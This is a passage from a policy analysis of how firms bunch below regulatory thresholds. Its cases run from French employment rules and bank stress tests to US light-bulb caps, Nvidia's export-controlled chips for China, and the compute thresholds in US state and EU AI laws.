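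The two sets of records often disagree, even for firms far from 50 employees. But the share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent at the 50-employee threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to understate by one, those with 51 by two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting because each of these errors brings the declared number to 49.

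Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, because an employer who lies to the tax or social security authorities risks fines and prison. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the entry for firm size does not affect the firm's tax bill, and a false figure carries no tax penalty. Inspectors have little interest in it. But it is often the only public figure for a firm's size, so a union looking for firms without a works council may rely on it.

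Data on works councils support this. The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, rose from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount passed 49. In many cases, declaring 49 employees seems to have been enough to avoid the duty.

The payroll evidence is more convincing because it measures staff directly. It may also explain why Garicano and colleagues found that firms with just under 50 employees looked unusually productive. A firm that declares 49 employees but has 55 will appear to produce more per employee than it does. If many firms above the line also ignored the rules, the 2.3 per cent estimate is unreliable, because it assumes they complied.

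A regulator with only the tax returns would have thought firms were refusing to grow, and might have relaxed the rules to let them hire. Counting employees independently would have worked better. An AI law that relies on developers' own estimates of training compute has the same weakness.

### What American banks' behaviour says about cost

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, added duties for banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further duties for those with more than $50 billion. Banks above $10 billion had to run annual stress tests, which estimate how they would fare in a bad recession.

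Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, estimated the cost of the duties from the number of banks just below the two lines. The data covered 19 years of bank reports, according to Columbia Business School. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, Alvero and colleagues put the total cost at 0.52 per cent of annual profits, or $4.16 million a year, enough to pay for about 52 compliance officers.

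The figure is well below most estimates from surveys of banks. A bank that wants lighter rules has a reason to exaggerate in a survey, but it loses money if it shrinks to avoid a cost that doesn't exist. Its behaviour is therefore better evidence, as long as the model uses the right cost of shrinking. If staying small is harder for banks than the model assumes, few will bunch just below the threshold even when the rules are expensive, and the estimate will be too low.

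Banks that reach $10 billion in assets also face a cap on their debit card fees. Banks just under that size may be protecting those fees, so we can't attribute a cluster there to stress tests alone.

The model assumes that banks bunch by actually holding fewer assets, and it estimates a small loss of lending, 0.065 per cent. Audits make outright misreporting harder for a bank than for a small French employer. A bank could still sell loans shortly before a reporting date and buy others afterwards, which would reduce its measured size more than its actual business.

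### American bulbs in the corner of each band

The United States began its own phase-out with the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. Congress sorted ordinary bulbs into four bands by brightness and capped the power in each. The last two columns of the table show the efficacy a bulb needed at the bottom and top of its band, calculated by dividing brightness by the power cap.

| Light output (lumens) | Power cap | In force from | Efficacy needed at the bottom | Efficacy needed at the top |
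| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,490–2,600 | 72 W | 2012 | 20.7 lm/W | 36.1 lm/W |
| 1,050–1,489 | 53 W | 2013 | 19.8 lm/W | 28.1 lm/W |
| 750–1,049 | 43 W | 2014 | 17.4 lm/W | 24.4 lm/W |
| 310–749 | 29 W | 2014 | 10.7 lm/W | 25.8 lm/W |

Each band of light output had a single power cap, so a brighter bulb within the band had to be more efficient to comply. The easiest bulb to make used all the power allowed and gave the least light the band accepted. Makers sold halogens at 72, 53, 43 and 29 watts, and common versions of the three brighter ones were rated at 1,490, 1,050 and 750 lumens, the minimum for their bands. A 43-watt bulb that gave 740 lumens would have fallen into the band below, where the cap was 29 watts.

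The American bulbs are better evidence than the European eco-halogens that manufacturers designed to a limit, because they matched a new law, rather than an existing label class, on both power and light output. There is also no obvious technical reason for a bulb to give 1,490 lumens.

The 29-watt bulb, by contrast, needed only 10.7 lm/W at the bottom of its band, about what an ordinary incandescent could achieve. A 29-watt halogen with an efficacy of 14 lm/W would give about 400 lumens, well above the minimum of 310.

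A 43-watt halogen used 28 per cent less power than the 60-watt bulb it replaced, but it was also about 12 per cent dimmer than the old bulb, which gave about 850 lumens. For the same amount of light, it saved about 19 per cent of the electricity. Congress had chosen caps that would cut the power of each common bulb by a little over a quarter, and makers achieved this partly by supplying less light.

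The rules were even easier to meet for "modified spectrum" bulbs, which have tinted glass that filters out some of the yellow light. Congress lowered their brightness bands by about a quarter to allow for the loss, so a tinted bulb could draw 43 watts and give as little as 563 lumens.

The caps were meant as a first stage. In December 2011, weeks before the first cap took effect, Congress barred the Energy Department from spending money on enforcement, but manufacturers had already converted their production lines. The 2007 act also set a fallback minimum of 45 lumens per watt that would apply from 2020 if the department failed to write adequate new standards in time. At that level, a 750-lumen bulb can draw at most about 17 watts, which rules out halogens.

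The Trump administration blocked this second stage in 2019. The Biden administration revived it, and full enforcement began in August 2023. Halogens designed for the first stage therefore stayed legal for more than three years after the fallback date.

### The sales trigger for exempt bulbs

Congress expected some buyers and sellers to turn to exempt bulbs. It told the Energy Department to track sales of five types: rough-service, vibration-service, three-way and shatter-resistant bulbs, and very bright ones of 2,601 to 3,300 lumens. The department had to forecast each type's sales from those of earlier years. If a type's sales in any year reached double the forecast, the department had to start writing a standard for it on a short deadline.

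Rough-service bulbs have extra supports for the filament so they survive knocks in places such as garages and workshops. Vibration-service bulbs have a similar purpose, and the law limited them to 60 watts and packs of no more than two. Sellers had to market each kind specifically for its intended use, but customers could still put one in a bedside lamp.

Sales of both types passed the trigger in 2015, the year after the caps reached 60-watt and 40-watt bulbs.

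| Exempt type | Forecast sales, 2015 | Actual sales, 2015 | Actual as a multiple of forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rough-service | 5.0 million | 10.9 million | 2.2 |
| Vibration-service | 2.6 million | 7.1 million | 2.7 |

The need for tough bulbs in places such as American garages is unlikely to have doubled suddenly. Many of the extra bulbs probably went into ordinary sockets, although the sales figures don't show where people used them. The surge was still modest, with combined sales of the two types about 10 million bulbs above forecast, or about one extra bulb for every 12 households.

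The Energy Department did not finish new standards for the two types by the deadline. Congress had set a default for that case, a limit of 40 watts and one bulb per pack, which the department wrote into its regulations in December 2017 and applied from January 2018. A 40-watt incandescent gives about 440 lumens, so it is a poor replacement for a 60-watt bulb, and selling it in single packs makes it more expensive. The other three types did not pass their triggers in 2015.

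The European Commission had also promised to watch sales of special purpose lamps, but it set no figure that would force it to act. The American trigger had a number, a deadline and a default that needed no new decision by Congress. Even so, the new limit came about two years after the end of the year in which sales doubled. The trigger would also have missed an exempt type whose sales rose by 90 per cent, however large that market was.

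### Those who stayed on the wrong side

Many makers and firms stayed on the worse side of a cut-off, even when a small change would have saved them money. With the tax in place, about 42 per cent of the car models that would otherwise have been just below the 22.5 mpg line were still there. In Canada, 71 models were within 0.3 litres per 100 kilometres of a better bracket in 2007. The following year, 37 of them (52 per cent) still fell short, including 15 whose ratings had not changed.

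The Canadian carmakers had only a few months to respond. They also couldn't improve a car by exactly the amount needed, because each available part or adjustment brings a fixed gain, and the next one may cost more than the tax.

In France, the jump from 50 to 70 per cent suggests that about 20 of every 100 firms just over the line changed their declaration because of it. Hardly any seem to have changed their actual size, since the payroll figures show no break at 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues had attributed the firms just above the line to data errors and the cost of adjusting staff numbers, but if firms hardly changed their size, those costs can explain little. Some employers instead ignored the duty to have a works council. About 40 per cent of firms that declared more than 49 employees had no council and were not trying to elect one.

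In Japan, about 90 per cent of car models did not gain weight to reach a step, but that figure overstates how often carmakers failed to respond to the incentive. It includes cars already at the bottom of a step, whose makers had nothing to gain from adding weight, and cars so far from the next step that the extra weight would have cost too much.

Sallee and Slemrod also found that popular cars were more likely to be on the cheaper side of a tax line. For example, a new underbody panel that cost $1 million to design and saved $1,000 in tax per car would pay for itself in under three months on a model that sells 5,000 a year, but would take two years on one that sells 500. The models whose makers ignored the lines were mostly very expensive, inefficient cars with few buyers. Those buyers would hardly notice a few hundred dollars and may even have liked the low rating as a sign of power.

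## AI chips redesigned to meet export limits

Sallee and Slemrod needed fuel ratings for hundreds of car models to show that carmakers designed cars around a tax threshold. The evidence is more direct for AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia, the leading maker, has repeatedly responded with weaker versions of chips it already sold elsewhere. Comparing these versions with the originals shows what Nvidia cut and kept.

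### The limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Department of Commerce, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wanted to stop China's armed forces from using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons, plan operations and run autonomous systems. It also objected to China's use of AI for surveillance.

A company could apply for a licence to sell a chip above the limits, but the bureau would normally refuse. A maker that crossed the line therefore lost nearly everything the chip could have earned in China, so F in the notch model was very large.

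A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits at once. One was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The other was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Data moving between a chip and its working memory did not count towards this rate.

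The bureau cared about links between chips because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Developers spread the training over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle while data moves between them.

The table uses Nvidia's specifications for its two main AI chips and the versions it made for China.

| Chip | Processing performance (limit 4,800) | Link speed (limit 600 GB/s) | Licence needed for China in 2022? |
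| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No |

The A100 was only 4 per cent over the performance limit and exactly at the link limit, so the bureau had probably drawn both lines around it. Nvidia announced the A800 a month after the rule came out, and the H800 followed in 2023. Both kept the full speed of the original chip at the arithmetic used in AI. (Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models.)

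The limit also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, so Nvidia had to make the cut permanent. It still slowed training only a little. If H100s spend 10 per cent of a training run waiting for data from one another, the run would take 12.5 per cent longer on H800s, whose links take 2.25 times as long to move the same data. Engineers can reduce this delay by having chips calculate while data is moving.

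DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this when it trained its V3 model in 2024. It reported using 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours in total, or roughly 57 days. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. Some of that work would have been necessary with H100s too, so the export limit doesn't account for all of it.

### Total processing performance and performance density

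A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits. The bureau had learned that some chips below the old limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the link-speed test. The new rule dropped that test and, according to the National Law Review, kept the old performance threshold, which alone was enough to restrict the A800 and H800.

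The bureau also tidied up the measure of performance, because companies had complained that they could calculate it in several ways. The new version, total processing performance (TPP), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips handle short numbers faster, and multiplying by the length roughly cancels that advantage. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies with the bit length, the highest score counts.

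If the bureau had limited only TPP, a maker could have divided a powerful chip into several small ones, each under the limit, and a buyer could have connected them. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Cutting an A100 in half would halve its TPP but leave its density at about 6.0. To lower the density, a maker has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs more.

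The rule set two levels of control for chips intended for data centres.

| Control on sales to China | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to the bureau | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Advance notice to the bureau | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

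Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, are exempt if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. At or above that level, exporting a gaming chip requires advance notice.

The upper density limit is again just below the A100's density, this time by about 2 per cent. The bureau gave companies about a month before the rule took effect. Some had asked for longer, but the bureau feared that Chinese buyers would use the extra time to stockpile chips.

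### The chips that followed

Nvidia prepared three data-centre chips (the H20, L20 and L2) and a gaming card (the RTX 4090D) for China under the new rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis published details of the data-centre chips within weeks of the rule. The table shows which limit each chip came closest to.

| Chip | Nearest limit | Chip's value | Distance below the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
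| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 2% |
| L2 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D | TPP of 4,800 (gaming chips) | about 4,710 | 2% |

All four chips are within 4 per cent of a limit, and four different limits are involved. Nvidia could not say that its products predated the rule, as makers of European eco-halogens could, because none of these chips existed before October 2023.

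The data-centre chips stayed below the thresholds that required only advance notice of a sale. Although Heim and Koessler's argument for light duties suggests that a developer would gain little by staying under such a threshold, chip makers had good reason to do so, because the notice started a 25-day review, after which the bureau could block the sale.

The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of it switched off. The switched-off parts still count towards the chip's area, which helps keep its performance density at 2.9. A smaller chip with the same performance would have been cheaper to make, but its density would have exceeded the 3.2 limit if its area were under 740 square millimetres.

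The RTX 4090D has about 11 per cent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of roughly 5,285. Its performance density of about 7.7 would have put it in the strictest class if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres. The exemption depends on how the maker designs and markets the chip, so a gaming card stays in the same class even if a buyer installs it in a server. This loophole is similar to the one for "special purpose" light bulbs in Europe, though the most powerful gaming chips exceed the TPP limit and can't use it.

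### What the H20 kept

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (4,000 GB/s against 3,350). It also matches the H100's link speed of 900 GB/s, which the bureau had stopped counting.

Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model, because a language model writes one token at a time and the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory for each one. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the chip reads 70 gigabytes per token, which takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 less than half a millisecond, so its slower processor hardly matters. For a single user, the weakened H20 would write about 19 per cent faster than the H100 it was meant to replace.

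The H20's advantage disappears when it serves many users at once. A chip can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them, and beyond about 37 users the H20's arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck. The H100 can serve many more users before this happens, if it has enough memory for all their conversations. The H20 is also much slower than the H100 at reading long prompts, because a chip can process many of a prompt's tokens together, which again makes arithmetic speed the bottleneck.

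The H20 was much worse than the H800 for training. If arithmetic speed were the only constraint, DeepSeek's 57-day run on 2,048 H800s would have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s. A developer could match the H800s' speed with 6.7 times as many H20s, but they would draw almost four times as much power.

The 2023 limits therefore held back training models much more than running them. This difference became more important as developers began to rely on inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce its answers. By 2025, many models generated thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and each token required another read from memory.

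### From the H20 ban to the H200 rule

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. According to a letter from Intel to Chinese customers, reported by the *Financial Times*, a chip needed a licence if its memory speed reached 1,400 GB/s, the speed of its other connections reached 1,100 GB/s, or the two together reached 1,700 GB/s. The H20's memory speed was almost three times the limit.

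Nvidia's next data-centre product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used cheaper and slower memory. Reuters reported the memory's speed as 1,398 GB/s, which is 0.14 per cent below the limit and closer than any of the other chips came. The product followed a chip designed to meet an earlier limit, on which Nvidia had lost billions.

The American government soon changed course. In July 2025 Nvidia said that officials had promised licences for the H20, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. But sales also depended on the Chinese authorities, who by then were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D as well. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

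In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the government. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, and Nvidia had not weakened it for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January 2026. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, over three times the 2023 limit.

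The bureau names one other chip as an example, the MI325X from Nvidia's rival AMD. By AMD's specifications, it has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 per cent below the new limit. AMD had already been selling the chip for over a year, so although the narrow gap looks like bunching, the regulator appears to have set the limit to fit an existing product, as with Australia's halogens.

Several conditions make it hard to design a new chip for this line:

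- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its quota is zero.
- The applicant must explain any change in the product's specifications since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

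These conditions follow Slemrod's advice to draw lines tightly, but the favoured chip is far more powerful than any chip Nvidia had redesigned for China since 2023. The rule also doesn't guarantee a sale, because the bureau can still refuse an application. The bureau expected only about 100 more applications a year.

### Renting chips in overseas data centres

A Chinese developer can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time over the internet from a data centre in another country. A company commenting on the first rule warned about this, and in 2023 the bureau replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. The bureau had also seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

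The 2023 rule covered the subsidiaries by requiring a licence for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The requirement came into doubt in 2025, when the government abandoned a wider set of chip controls, and the bureau confirmed it only in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A data centre with a non-Chinese owner could still buy chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

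A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers rental. It aims to treat remote use more like physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after buying the chips.

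Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s. If they ran at half their peak speed, they would take about 194 days to train the 70-billion-parameter model that 10,000 H100s could train in 15 days. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power for research or a modest model, but not enough to train a large one quickly.

The threshold gives data-centre operators a reason to split up their computing. The bureau counts linked data centres as one if they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

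Splitting chips across data centres would work better for running models than for training them. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which they could not do across unconnected sites. But a company can put a copy of a finished model in each of ten data centres and send each user to one of them. If the sites had no other links, each could stay below 12 million TPP. The limit would therefore restrict training more than use, as with the H20.

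The rule is also meant to stop designers from understating their chips' power to the factories that make them. Factories already have to presume that advanced chips from designers without US approval are restricted data-centre chips, and the new rule narrows the ways to rebut that presumption.

It is too early to see how data centres will respond. Those already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, and companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

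### Whether the limits failed

The bureau itself judged that the 2022 limits had failed. Nvidia's redesigned chips kept the performance that mattered most, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips the rule allowed. The bureau closed the gap for new sales a year later, but it couldn't take back the H800s already in Chinese data centres.

The 2023 limits are harder to judge, partly because officials seemed to want two different things. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to allow AI work in China, she would control it "the very next day". Later that month she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell most kinds of AI chip to China, though not the most powerful. Her warning would make the H20 an evasion, but her later remarks would make it the kind of product the rule was supposed to leave on the market.

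Considerable evidence supports the second view. The H20 gave Chinese developers much less training power per chip than the H800. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American companies also kept revenue that might otherwise have gone to Chinese chip makers. Nvidia's sales in China and Hong Kong, including gaming products, rose from about $10 billion in the year ending January 2024 to about $17 billion the next year.

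That sales figure also supports the opposite view, because a limit on each chip doesn't limit how many chips a country can buy, and large numbers of H20s made up for some of their weakness. The chips were also very good at running models, and the bureau's list of military uses included planning and target recognition, which require running a model as well as training one.

How much the limits slowed Chinese AI is unclear. Developers there also used chips bought before the rules, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented overseas, and nobody knows what they would have built with free access to H100s. A shortage of chips may also have pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, which would offset part of the delay. The evidence best supports the view that the 2023 limits made training slower and more expensive but did little to restrict the use of finished models. The US government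 seems to have reached a similar conclusion in April 2025, when it began to count memory speed in its limits.

### Why a chip is easier to redesign than a model

Nvidia could produce its chips for China quickly because a chip maker can switch off processing units or limit links in an existing design. Makers do this routinely to sell chips with a few faulty parts as a cheaper version. An AI developer can't reduce the computation used to train a model after training it, so it has to plan a smaller run in advance or start again.

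A chip also has several qualities that its maker can adjust separately. Nvidia reduced link speed and kept arithmetic performance when the bureau counted link speed, and it reduced arithmetic performance and kept the links and memory when the bureau counted arithmetic. Cutting a model's training compute, by contrast, affects almost everything the model does, and making up for the cut takes research.

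Competition also gives AI developers less reason than chip makers to stay just under a limit. All American chip makers faced the same export limits, so Chinese customers couldn't legally buy a better American chip, and Nvidia lost few sales to its usual rivals by offering them a weaker one. It could also keep selling the full version elsewhere. A developer that held back its best model to stay under a compute threshold would lose customers to any rival that accepted the duties and trained a larger model. It would also have to pay for a second training run if it wanted a smaller model for just one country.

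In the notch model, F was very large for these chips because exceeding the limit meant losing the Chinese market, while k was small. F is much smaller under AI laws that require testing and reporting, and k is probably larger for a frontier model. Most frontier developers therefore have less reason than Nvidia to redesign their products to stay under a threshold, unless the models they plan to build are already close to it.

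## What the AI model laws count, exempt and can amend

Unlike a chip above the export limits, an AI model above a law's compute limit can still go on sale, but its developer takes on extra duties. How much the developer could gain by staying below the limit depends on which operations the law counts, what the duties cost, and whether the regulator can impose them on a model below the limit anyway.

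### How 10²⁶ became the American line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Heim and Koessler, companies had to notify the federal government when they planned or began work on such a model and report how they protected its parameters. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order was rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

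California's SB 1047 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ to reach $100 million. The cost test would therefore have set the effective limit, and it would have exempted larger models as computing got cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because a law aimed at the largest models might overlook smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

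A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It has no cost test but puts its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. Its definition of a frontier model included a $100 million computing cost, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The governor then negotiated amendments, and the final version matches California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template.

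| Instrument | Line | Compute that counts | Money test | Models modified by another company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Training; no detailed rules | None | No separate line |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Whatever adds to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data, but not failed experiments | None | Modifier responsible above a third of the original compute |
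| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Training | Training cost above $100 million | Separate line at 3 × 10²⁵ |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE, Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | First training run and the developer's later changes; synthetic data and failed runs not mentioned | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, for the heavier duties | No separate line |

### Which operations count

The three state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. A developer therefore can't train a model to just under 10²⁶ operations, improve it heavily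 and report only the operations from the original run.

The European Commission gives much more detail. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer has another model write 100 samples of training text and keeps only the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute spent testing the finished model doesn't count, and neither does compute spent on experiments whose results the developer discards, even if its staff learn something from them.

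The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. For example, training a parent model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Generating 5 trillion tokens of text with the parent, at two operations per parameter per token, would take another 5 × 10²⁴, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on that text would take 2.1 × 10²⁴. Only the last two amounts count towards the smaller model's official total, which is 7.1 × 10²⁴. That is below the line, although the parent is far above it.

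If the developer published the synthetic text, the total would fall to 2.1 × 10²⁴, because the Commission doesn't count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data. It reasons that nobody may be able to tell such text from the rest of the internet. That is sensible when a developer finds the text online, but it is a poor reason to exempt the compute a developer used to make the text itself.

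Splitting a training run into stages is less likely to keep a model under a threshold. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of its main training run as work on the same model, so renaming a later version doesn't restart the count. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should cover two affiliates that each train half of a model. California's act adds affiliates' revenues together but has no similar wording about joint action.

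A separate company can also do the later training. The Commission would normally treat that company as the new provider only if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The limit is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. But this allows a lot of further training on the largest models. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could use 10²⁵ operations to modify it, as many as the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming its provider. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, and the original is a systemic-risk model, a fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations applies instead.

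Few companies are likely to cross either line soon. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the largest fine-tuning run they knew of, apart from one for a small robotics model, took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission calls the one-third rule "primarily forward-looking".

The state laws seem not to cover most companies that modify existing models. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute it has used, or intends to use, on the model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with little compute would not meet that test, whatever its revenue.

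### How large the jump in duties is

| Instrument | Duties above the line | Maximum penalty | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Notify the government, report on security, share red-teaming results | None set in the order | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
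| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
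| Illinois SB 315 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

In the three states, a developer with revenue of $500 million or less faces a much smaller jump in obligations. It has to publish seven basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and the languages it supports. It also has to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois, but not New York, forbid it to punish safety staff who raise concerns, and in California an employee could sue it for retaliation. The state-law penalties in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that never published these facts would face no fine under those provisions.

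Large developers must write and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York and Illinois charge them a share of the cost of administering the law.

If all this takes ten extra employees at $300,000 each and a $1 million audit, it would cost roughly $4 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the lowest revenue at which the duties apply. With the k of $50 million used in the earlier notch example, only developers planning models up to 33 per cent above the line would shrink them to get under it. The true cost may well be lower, because California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

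A company also takes on most of this cost with its first frontier model. California and New York treat a developer as a frontier developer once it "has trained" a frontier model, and the framework then covers all its frontier models. Keeping the next model under the threshold would save little more than one transparency report and the risk assessments behind it. If those cost $250,000, the range in which shrinking a model saves money falls to about 7 per cent above the threshold.

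The European jump is probably larger relative to the project. Duties costing $4 million would add 57 per cent to Heim and Koessler's estimated computing bill of $7 million for a model at 10²⁵ operations, but only 6 per cent to their $70 million estimate at 10²⁶. If k is also a tenth as large, at $5 million, developers would gain by shrinking models planned at up to 2.4 times the line. The $4 million and $5 million are invented, but the AI Act does lack a revenue test that would exempt a small developer whose model is just above its limit.

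Ignoring the duties is much riskier in Europe than in the United States. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of up to €300 million, but it would barely notice the American penalties.

### Early notification and rebuttal

The lower European cut-off of 10²³ operations brings a general-purpose model under the Act's ordinary duties. Its provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission chose the number because developers use about that many operations to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The cut-off applies only to models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text, so it doesn't cover a model of any size that can only forecast the weather. It is also only an indicator, and there can be exceptions both above and below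 it. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10²² operations would still have a general-purpose model if the model were, exceptionally, good at a wide range of tasks.

Developers should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect it to pass 10²⁵. If they expect to stay below that line, they should keep counting for as long as they develop the model. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ can therefore use only another 10²⁴ to improve the model before the duties apply. This makes aiming just below the line a poor plan for anyone who expects to update a product for years.

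A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, but it must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model will not match the most advanced models. The Commission doesn't accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, since the purpose of the duties is to require those safeguards. It also treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time, so the same model may be easier to exempt two years later.

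The Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so developers just above it have the best chance of escaping the classification. In the notch model, these developers also have the most reason to shrink their models. A company planning 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations might do better to train the model it wants and contest the classification. But the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides, and the company can't be sure of the outcome.

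### Designating a model and moving the line

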